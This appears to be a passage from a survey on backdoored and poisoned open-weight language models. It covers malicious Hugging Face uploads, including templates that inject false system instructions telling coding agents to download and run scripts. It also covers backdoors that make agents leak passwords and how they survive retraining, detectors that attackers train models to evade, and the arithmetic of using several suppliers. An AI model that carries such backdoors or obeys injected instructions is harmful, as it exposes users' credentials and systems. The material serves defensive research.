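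Compression can also activate hidden behaviour. Most people who run models on their own machines use quantised copies, in which each weight is stored in fewer bits. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, showed that an attacker can prepare a model whose malicious behaviour stays hidden at full precision and appears after someone converts it to GGUF. The volunteer who makes the compressed copy may be honest. A buyer who tests only the original can miss the behaviour, because the copy has different weights.

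Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a pretrained model that exposes the data a buyer later uses to fine-tune it, as Haryati and Zychlinski note.

### What attackers have uploaded

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal information from text. By 7 May a fake copy topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

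The false model had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. The AI security company HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names in one of two patterns, which suggests that a program created them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people ran the script. The number could be a tiny fraction of the downloads, but the false popularity probably helped to attract victims.

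The safest file format and the strictest loading settings would not have protected users who followed the instructions, because the harmful part was an ordinary script that they ran by hand. The script fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change what it did without changing anything on the hub. A scan of the repository could find the script but not everything it might later download.

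HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script under another account, uploaded on 24 April and named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Some of the attackers' servers were also used in a campaign that spread malware through npm, a site for JavaScript software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox is the only known user of that campaign's malware. HiddenLayer says only that the two campaigns may be linked, in which case the same people were probably attacking software libraries and models with much the same tools.

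In a smaller case from the same month, Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found a repository whose adapter files ran code as soon as someone loaded them. The code collected sensitive files and settings and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May. Its name included "test", so it may have been an experiment, although the code collected real data.

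The largest published search came in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, uploaded by two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected may be lower than the "2400+ victims" in the title.

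The first account had uploaded two models advertised as "uncensored", meaning they should refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that programs running GGUF models never read. At first, nothing could start the trojan. On 26 November the attacker changed the templates so that every answer began with a command that would start the trojan if the user copied and ran it. Chatting with the model could not by itself infect a computer, according to the Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record what the user typed and take pictures with the webcam.

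These two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). People who downloaded them before 26 November received the trojan but not the template that showed them the command to start it. Düzgün counted the downloads only a day later, so most of the 1,946 copies probably never showed the command.

The safetensors loader rejects any file that contains more data than the listed weights account for, so the trojan could not have been included in the weights file, but the altered template would have worked just as well.

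The other account's three models, with 482 downloads, targeted coding agents. When a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Nobody has established what the script did. These models contained a backdoor in the strict sense and targeted the same kind of agent as Haryati and Zychlinski's laboratory attack, but the backdoor was in the template, where Düzgün could read it.

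Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its checksum matched the malicious file's. Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from other hubs or from the computers of people who already have it.

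Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is not the chance of downloading something malicious, because it covers only GGUF files with suspicious templates or hidden data and counts every repository equally, though people download some far more often than others. It is also a poor measure of how many attackers have tried, because Hugging Face and security companies had already removed many bad uploads.

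Other counts are much higher, partly because they include different things. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face had hosted hundreds of malicious models able to run code on users' machines. In late November, JFrog found 3,501 demonstration pages and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty, that attackers had created to spread malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes how criminals had used the site earlier in the year to store a malicious Android app. In both cases the attackers used Hugging Face for free hosting or advertising, and the victims never ran a poisoned model.

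### Has anyone found a learned backdoor outside the laboratory?

None of the incident reports above describes a backdoor that an attacker had trained into a model's weights. Each malicious upload relied on code, a script, an altered template or extra data attached to a file. In their survey of earlier attacks, Haryati and Zychlinski mention malicious pickle files that researchers found on public hubs, but the trained backdoors they discuss all come from researchers' demonstrations. Someone may still have found an attacker's trained backdoor and not disclosed it, or published the finding somewhere less prominent.

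This is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because the searches could not have found them. Düzgün's tool reads templates and looks for hidden data without running the model, and the hub's scanners look for dangerous code. A model with a learned backdoor and a clean template would pass both.

Victims would also struggle to recognise a learned backdoor. An insecure suggestion from a backdoored coding assistant would look like an ordinary defect. If an agent leaked a password, investigators would have many more likely explanations to check first, such as a phishing email or a careless employee. A password-stealing program, by contrast, leaves a file that an analyst can take apart. The next section covers methods that try to find learned backdoors directly.

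A better reason to think that learned backdoors have been uncommon so far is that criminals had easier ways to get what they wanted. In the known cases, they wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, which a script or trojan can steal as soon as someone runs it. A learned backdoor is useful to an attacker only if someone connects the model to valuable systems and the trigger then appears. Until recently, few people gave downloaded models that kind of access.

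That reason is becoming weaker, since the second account in Düzgün's report was already targeting agents. It also never applied well to a government or a spy, who might want access to one particular company and be willing to wait years for it. Such an attacker would gain the most from a method that no scanner detects, and would be the least likely to appear in a list of incidents.

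## Can a buyer train away or detect an inherited backdoor?

Many developers retrain a downloaded model before they use it. For example, the makers of the coding tool Cursor built their model Composer 2 by training another developer's model, Kimi K2.5 (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). If such training also removed hidden behaviour, buyers could worry much less about poisoned base models, but otherwise they have to find the behaviour before they can remove it.

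### What clean training removes

Zhan and colleagues planted the same backdoor in three Qwen coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When an agent running one of these models read code containing a certain comment, it sent the attacker's server a file that usually holds passwords. To simulate an honest developer who didn't know about the backdoor, the researchers then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of an agent solving software problems, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing bugs. To measure attack success, they gave each model 100 unfinished tasks containing the trigger comment and counted how often it responded with the upload.

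The last two columns of the table come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's data, the developer's data and the test data partly overlapped.

| Model size | On release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Earlier version, after fine-tuning | Earlier version, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 49% | 55% |
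| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 44% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | – | – |

Fine-tuning removed most of the hidden behaviour, and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. With 100 test tasks, a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so a one-point change is not evidence of a real difference.

Even a 7% chance per encounter can be dangerous if an agent meets the trigger many times, as Hu and colleagues expected theirs would. If the encounters were independent, ten of them would give the attacker a 52% chance of getting the passwords. At 20% per encounter, the chance would be 89%.

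For the smallest model, 8% of attacks survived fine-tuning in one version of the experiment and 49% in the other. This gap is a good reason not to rely on any single figure. A buyer can't know which version is closer to their own case, since that depends partly on what data the attacker used.

The models were also weak at programming. After all the training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the 300 tasks in a standard benchmark. Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut its score from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer could have noticed by comparing it with the original. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well clean training works against a backdoor in a capable agent whose performance hasn't visibly suffered.

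Further clean training reduced the attack's success rate, but the size of the drop seemed to depend on the data. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records, the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then switched to 4,871 new records, and after 3,100 more steps it fell to 2%. The new records showed failed attempts at tasks rather than successful ones, so novelty alone may not explain the improvement. The team didn't establish whether the model still performed its intended tasks as well as before.

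### Why clean tasks put little pressure on a backdoor

If no example in supervised fine-tuning contains the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean one can produce the same outputs on every example, so nothing in the training specifically removes the backdoor. It weakens only when an update made for another purpose happens to change weights that the backdoor also relies on. These changes can add up, as the fall from 100% to 20% shows. They probably become rarer once the model has little left to learn from its examples, which may be why a second long run on the same records had so little effect.

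This kind of reinforcement learning rewards the agent for completing its task, and an agent that uploads passwords can still fix the bug. The experiment also used much less reinforcement learning than fine-tuning, with a twentieth as many steps and a peak learning rate one hundredth of the fine-tuning rate, so the weights probably moved very little. Buyers evidently can't count on a short final round of reinforcement learning to remove a backdoor, but a longer or stronger one might do more.

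In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors survived clean training almost intact. The backdoors made agents send users' private details to an attacker when a trigger appeared. The team retrained poisoned models on up to 5,000 clean examples of tool use, and the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of tasks. They also retrained web-browsing agents on a clean version of the dataset they had originally poisoned, and the attack still succeeded every time. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised the share of tasks an agent completed from 35% to 45%, but the attack's success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%.

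The two teams measured attack success differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues checked a single response. The clean training in the tool-use experiment also had little to do with the test, since only 70 examples came from the airline-booking setting in which the team tested the agents and the rest were general examples of tool use.

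A third result, from *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), falls between these two. The team built a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions that a company gives its assistant, once the input passed a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

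Safety training can also fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) with models that inserted security flaws into code when a trigger appeared. According to Zhan and colleagues, the backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Hubinger and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Newer methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which a variant of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity, rather than its inputs, removed backdoors more effectively even though the trainers did not know the trigger.

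A supplier can also design a backdoor to survive the buyer's retraining. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, 76% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded after the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Retraining can even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in vision encoders, networks that turn images into a form other software can use. The backdoors stayed dormant until a buyer fine-tuned the encoders on clean images, after which the attack succeeded up to 97% of the time. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger in a language model. A buyer who tests a model only on arrival could therefore approve it and then activate the backdoor, so it makes sense to test again after retraining.

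### File scans and signatures

A file scan can find known malicious code in a download, or flag a format that could carry malicious code. A clean scan doesn't show that the download is safe, because scanners can miss malformed files and can't detect learned behaviour.

A signature helps with a different problem, which is detecting changes made after the supplier signed the model. The supplier computes a checksum of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the supplier's public key can then check that the signature matches the files. If a hub, an intruder or a faulty download has changed even one weight, the check fails. It also fails if the chat template has been altered, provided the signature covers the whole package and not just the weights.

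A valid signature proves whose key signed a file, but not that the file is harmless. The people who uploaded the malicious GGUF models in November 2026 could have signed them with their own keys, and the signatures would have been valid. A signature from OpenAI on the real Privacy Filter could have exposed the fake copy, but only to users who knew to look for the signature.

Provenance records go further back than signatures, listing the data, code and earlier models that went into a model. Each contributor can sign its own entry. A buyer can use such a record to avoid a model that descends from one already found to be malicious, but tracing a model's lineage is difficult if nobody kept records. A record may also correctly name a public web archive as a source without anyone knowing that some of its pages are poisoned, and a dishonest supplier can leave entries out.

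Signatures and records are probably most useful after someone discovers an attack, when buyers need to work out which models are affected and who released them.

### Testing a model's behaviour

Guessing a backdoor's trigger is impractical because there are too many possibilities. One small model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token triggers and 119 trillion three-token ones. Automated search has not solved this. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, search methods that used the model's gradients recovered about 16% of the planted triggers in one family of models. The organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

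Testers don't always need the exact trigger to expose a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful responses. *TokenScanner* (2026), which studied adapters for image generators, found that fragments of a trigger and words similar to it often worked. This gives testers more ways to find a backdoor, but an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

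A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than a word or phrase. Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences against their length-based backdoor. The first deletes words that look out of place, and it failed because no word was out of place. Even with this defence at its most aggressive setting, the attack worked 90.5% of the time, and the small drop came mainly from inputs that the deletions had made too short to trigger it. The second searches for outputs that the model produces suspiciously readily, and it found nothing relevant. The third mixes each input with other text and checks whether the answer stays oddly constant. It detected the backdoor only when the added text happened to make the input long enough to trigger it.

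Wen and colleagues point out that their backdoor can in principle be detected. A tester who suspected that length was the trigger could write the same request at several lengths and look for a sudden change in the model's behavior. But the attacker chooses the trigger, so the tester first has to guess what kind it is.

Some hidden behaviour has no fixed trigger or output. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, examined models that secretly favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. When the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, five kinds of test with prepared prompts detected nothing in 3,150 attempts across seven models, even if the auditors knew the circumstances that triggered the favouritism. When they knew the politician's name, the best test on any model succeeded in 17% of attempts, and most succeeded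 in none. Without the name, an automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones either.

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another language model to rate sample conversations for signs of trouble, and it picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. Boisvert and colleagues screened their agents' training data with four safety models and had much worse results. The most sensitive model flagged 7.5% of poisoned examples and 9.3% of clean ones in the web-browsing data that they had poisoned directly.

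The two results are probably compatible. The poisoned conversations in the loyalty study openly encouraged harmful acts, so a careful reader could spot them, but a poisoned record of an agent's work may contain just one extra, routine-looking tool call. In any case, a buyer who downloads finished weights usually doesn't have the training data to screen.

### Looking inside the model

The buyer of an open-weight model can examine the model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. One of the most promising tools is Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026 as *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Language models tend to memorise unusual training text, and the scanner uses this to try to make a model reproduce pieces of any poisoned data it was trained on, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It looks for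 strings that recur, then tests how each one affects the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false alarms. It did less well on six models that inserted varied security flaws into code, finding a working trigger in most but not all of them. It mainly targets fixed triggers, so it might miss a backdoor triggered by a condition such as length.

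Its reliance on memorised text may be another weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the hidden behaviour. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a second model made that text stand out, but a smaller sample might not have included it.

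Khilar's own method examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. It requires a copy of the original model that the auditor trusts. The auditor subtracts the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's to isolate what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger, the effect should be unusually strong for the trigger's tokens.

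On its own, this measurement is almost useless because the scores mostly reflect the original model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model. The remedy is to score about five clean fine-tunes of that model and calculate how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model lies above their average. In one test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

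The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with a few hundred million parameters each. The method flagged none of six clean models, but six are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Even a test that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would flag none of six about one time in twenty.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. It still worked against several attackers who restricted which weights they changed, but failed completely against models trained to pass it. These models' backdoors worked on every triggered prompt, and their ordinary accuracy was unchanged. Publishing a test of this kind may therefore help attackers as well as buyers.

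This approach needs a trusted original, which is a more basic limit for the company with the coding assistant. If the company trusts the base model's developer, it could use this approach to check an adapter or a fine-tuned version that a stranger made. It can't check the base model itself, because there is no clean model to compare it with.

It is also unclear whether methods of this kind work on large models. Khilar cites a study of detectors that classify adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights. The detectors' AUC was 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".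 TokenScanner had more encouraging results, with no false alarms on 120 clean adapters in each setting, but those adapters were for image generators, and the clean ones had the same training settings as the poisoned ones.

A backdoor detector can raise far more false alarms outside its developers' tests. Watch the Weights learns from clean data which internal activity is normal and flags anything unusual. Khilar notes that its developers reported catching between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts while flagging at most 1% of clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their agents, using the kind of substitute data that a buyer might have. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so its alerts would barely help a buyer tell attacks from harmless tasks.

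A buyer can also monitor the model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a simple classifier that used the internal activity of the "sleeper agent" models to predict when they were about to misbehave. It scored above 0.99 on a scale similar to AUC, even when its training examples revealed nothing about the trigger, so it could be very useful to a buyer who never finds the trigger. But nobody had trained those models to evade the classifier, and this method may not work on other kinds of model.

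Finding traces of a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models switch language and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of those features detected the trigger but didn't control the model's response. Switching off certain other features did suppress the language switching, so disabling a backdoor this way may be possible, but the researchers already knew the trigger when they looked for those features.

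### What the undetectability proofs cover

Better tools may raise these detection rates, but mathematical limits apply to any tool. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved two main results about a dishonest party who trains a model for someone else.

The first result concerns testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to backdoor any model with digital signatures, which suppliers also use to sign files. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and misbehaves only if it does. The attacker has the secret key and can easily produce such inputs. To find one, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume no practical computer can do. If that assumption holds, no feasible amount of behavioural testing can distinguish the backdoored model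 from the original. The proof doesn't cover testers who inspect the weights.

The second result does cover the weights, but it applies to far fewer models. Some simple learning methods begin by generating random numbers that determine which features of the data the model will use. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with those numbers, while otherwise following the prescribed method and using the prescribed data. Even someone with the complete model and all its training data can't tell the tampered numbers from properly generated ones without solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

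Khilar notes that the second proof applies to networks with two layers. Later papers extend similar guarantees to larger image networks, and one covers a class of deep networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail to detect the backdoor. These results mean that no practical test can certify every possible model as clean, so a scanner that works well on today's backdoors isn't guaranteed to catch those that a skilled supplier might build. They don't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a large language model.

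All these constructions assume an attacker who controls more than the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot get the same protection. This holds at least when the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the poisoned examples' labels, meaning the responses those examples teach.

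Suppose an attacker uses a certain number of labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers. The training procedure has then turned those examples into a trigger recogniser. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a recogniser about as accurate as the attacker's. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule from examples, the defender fails, but the attacker's model never learns the rule either.

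Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker and the defender both became more successful as the number of examples grew. When learning the rule was as hard as solving a standard problem in cryptography, neither did better than chance.

An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web therefore can't give a backdoor the kind of protection that Goldwasser and colleagues described, as long as the attack fits Kaneko's definition. A supplier who controls the weights or the randomness in training might be able to. The defender in Kaneko's result also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer is unlikely to have before an attack, so the result is more useful to investigators who have already captured some triggers and want to block the rest.

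### The risk that remains

A careful buyer can check signatures, scan the files, look for triggers, retrain on varied clean data and test again. These steps should greatly reduce the risk from an attacker who has not prepared for them. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 candidate models has a backdoor and that a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did. A model that passes would then have about a one in 8,000 chance of containing a backdoor. If the buyer missed a backdoor, retraining might still cut its success rate from nearly 100% to between 2% and 49% each time the trigger appears, going by the results of Zhan and colleagues.

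If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would still flag about 11 clean models for every backdoored one it caught. The buyer would need to be able to investigate the flagged models or reject them all.

This calculation doesn't apply to a supplier who expects a careful buyer. Such a supplier can strengthen the backdoor against retraining and adjust the model until it passes published scans, so the buyer can't multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent. The 76% that survived retraining and the complete failure of Khilar's scan came from separate experiments on different models, but *Poison-then-Hide* gives some idea of what happens when one attacker tries to defeat both retraining and scanning. Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their dormant backdoors. Six did not work reliably because they either seriously damaged the model's normal performance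 or let the backdoor return after clean fine-tuning. The seventh worked on only one type of model.

The remaining risk therefore depends mostly on who the attacker is. The checks probably leave only a small risk from an opportunist who uploads a poisoned adapter, but nobody has good evidence that the same is true for a capable supplier, or for a government that can pressure one. Besides limiting what its assistant may do without approval, the company with the coding assistant could compare the assistant's suggestions with those of another supplier's model. This helps only if the second model doesn't have the same backdoor.

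## How much protection does a second or third supplier give?

*Sourcing diversity* means using models or components from several suppliers for the same function. The company with the coding assistant could divide its work among several suppliers, have their models check one another, or use one model and keep others in reserve. These arrangements protect against different kinds of harm, and for some kinds of harm, using three suppliers is worse than using one.

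To compare the arrangements, suppose each of three suppliers has a 2% chance of being compromised over some period, meaning that an attacker hides harmful behaviour in what it supplies. The 2% is invented, as are the other inputs to the calculations below unless the text names a source, so the results don't show how large the real risk is.

### Dividing the work, checking it or keeping a spare

Suppose also, for now, that the suppliers have nothing in common, so a compromise at one makes a compromise at another no more likely. If each model serves a third of the company's programmers, the expected share of work affected is still 2%, as with one supplier. But the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.02³, or one in 125,000.

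Dividing the work therefore makes a partial compromise more likely and a total one much less likely. This helps if a bad model harms only its own work. But if a single security hole anywhere in the company's code would let an attacker into everything, dividing the work increases the risk, because the relevant figure is then the 5.9% chance that at least one model is bad.

The three models can check one another if all of them answer every question and a program accepts the majority answer. An attack then succeeds only if at least two suppliers are compromised, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. This is about a seventeenth of the risk with one supplier. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that any two compromised models will give the same wrong answer at the same time.

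With two suppliers, a program can compare their answers and stop when they differ, though it can't settle the disagreement by majority vote. A wrong answer then gets through only if both suppliers are compromised, which has a 0.04% chance of happening. But there is a 4% chance that at least one supplier is compromised and can interrupt the work. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes pairs of ordinary programs that work this way. When the two programs in a pair disagree, the pair shuts off and another pair can take over.

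A supplier kept in reserve helps only after the company notices a problem and switches, so it does not reduce the 2% chance that the model in use is compromised. The software equivalent is the recovery block, which runs one version of a program, tests the result and tries another version if the test fails. The protection can be no better than the test. If the company's checks caught half of all attacks, the risk would fall from 2% to about 1%, and further spares would hardly change it.

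### The shared fraction

Real suppliers may well depend on the same upstream source. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components from one shared cause, such as a flood that stops every pump in a building. The usual model, which Rausand explains in *Common Cause Failures*, splits each component's failure rate into an independent part and a part from a cause that affects all the components. β is the shared part divided by the total. For AI suppliers, β is the *shared fraction*, the proportion of a supplier's chance of being compromised that comes from a cause common to all of them.

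Write p for the 2% chance. The shared cause then strikes with probability βp, and each supplier is compromised separately with probability q = (1 − β)p. The vote fails if the shared cause strikes, or if it doesn't but at least two suppliers are compromised separately:

P(vote fails) ≈ βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³)

At β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.20% and separate compromises add just under 0.10%, for a total of 0.30%. At β = 0.5, the total is 1.03%, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

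| Suppliers that vote | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Three | 0.12% | 0.30% | 1.03% |
| Five | 0.008% | 0.21% | 1.00% |
| As the number grows without limit | 0 | 0.20% | 1.00% |

The last row follows from the formula. Extra suppliers shrink only the second term, because an attacker needs more separate compromises to win a majority. The shared cause affects every supplier, so the first term stays the same and the risk can't fall below βp. One supplier's risk is p, so adding suppliers can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of about 1/β. This limit is tenfold at β = 0.1 and twofold at β = 0.5, where the third supplier already brings almost all the available benefit.

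Engineers have estimated β for physical equipment. Rausand reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 sets β with a checklist of about 40 questions, which gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites older work in which the values supported by some data ranged from 7% to 40%. In an example from that work, a system needs at least two of its three components to function and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but has to fail less than 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for common causes. These β values describe hardware that nobody was attacking, so they are a poor guide to β for AI suppliers.

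The model also assumes that a shared cause affects either every supplier or none. Suppose instead that two of the three suppliers build on the same base model, which accounts for half of each one's 2% risk, while the third shares nothing with them. The vote fails in 1.05% of cases, slightly more often than if all three had shared the base. The third supplier doesn't help when the base is compromised, because the other two outvote it. If the company required all three models to agree, a wrong answer would get through in only 0.02% of cases, but any one supplier could halt the work.

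Rausand also warns that lowering β in the formula while keeping p at 2% shifts the shared risk to the individual suppliers instead of removing it. Going from β = 0.5 to β = 0 this way would cut the risk of a failed vote from 1.03% to 0.12%. Securing the shared source would remove the shared risk, so each supplier's chance of being compromised would fall to 1% and the vote would fail in only 0.03% of cases.

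### Why separately built systems fail together

The β model concerns whether suppliers are compromised. An older theory deals with what happens on each input and shows that systems can fail together even if their makers never had any contact.

To make software for uses such as flight control very reliable, engineers considered having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this may gain less than people expect. Of all the programs that teams might write to one specification, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. If three of these programs are chosen at random, the probability that their majority vote fails is the average of 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³ over all the inputs the system will meet.

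If every input causes 2% of the possible programs to fail, the formula gives the same 0.12% as before. But suppose a tenth of the inputs each cause 20% of programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A program still fails on 2% of inputs on average, but the vote fails on 1.04%. If 2% of the inputs cause every program to fail, the vote also fails on 2%, so the two extra programs don't help. Voting can even raise the failure rate, as when one input in 30 causes 60% of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures. A single program then still fails 2% of the time on average, but the vote fails 2.16% of the time.

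Programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest cause 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed independence would order five programs to get below one failure in a billion, but would actually need 17. In another example, the system is most reliable with seven programs, and adding more makes it less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so these distributions were hypothetical.

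Using different methods can reduce the problem, because the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. For two programs A and B built by different methods, the chance that both fail on the same input is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

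The last term is the covariance of the two failure rates across inputs. It is positive if B tends to fail more often on the inputs where A fails more often, and zero if there is no such tendency. If it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would, which Littlewood and Miller showed is possible in theory. For systems that need two of three versions to work, however, they found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods without assuming conditions that nobody can check in practice.

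The formula also shows that when two suppliers both deliver backdoored models, the risk of both models misbehaving at once depends on how often their triggers appear in the same prompt. Suppose each model's trigger appears in one prompt out of 1,000. If the models have the same trigger, both misbehave on one prompt in 1,000. If the triggers are unrelated, both misbehave on one prompt in a million. If the triggers never appear in the same prompt, the models never misbehave together, and the covariance is slightly negative. Comparing the two models' answers would almost always expose a backdoor in the last two cases, but might never do so in the first.

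Aircraft makers disagreed about whether using different software versions was worth the cost. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used them in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Each company used more than one type of processor. By 2001 there were no reports of catastrophic failures from software design faults in safety-critical systems that used diverse versions. That is mildly encouraging, but too little data had been published to show how much the diversity contributed, or whether spending the same money another way would have achieved more. The company with the coding assistant faces a similar choice between paying for a second supplier and spending that money on limiting what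 its first model can do.

### Leaks, wrong answers and lost service

The benefit of extra suppliers also depends on how many of them an attacker needs. The table applies the 2% chance to three kinds of harm. For the last, the 2% is the chance that a supplier stops working.

| Harm | One supplier | Three, β = 0 | Three, β = 0.1 | Three, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supplier leaks secrets that all of them can see | 2% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
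| A wrong answer wins a majority vote | 2% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 1.03% |
| No supplier is working | 2% | 0.0008% | 0.20% | 1.00% |

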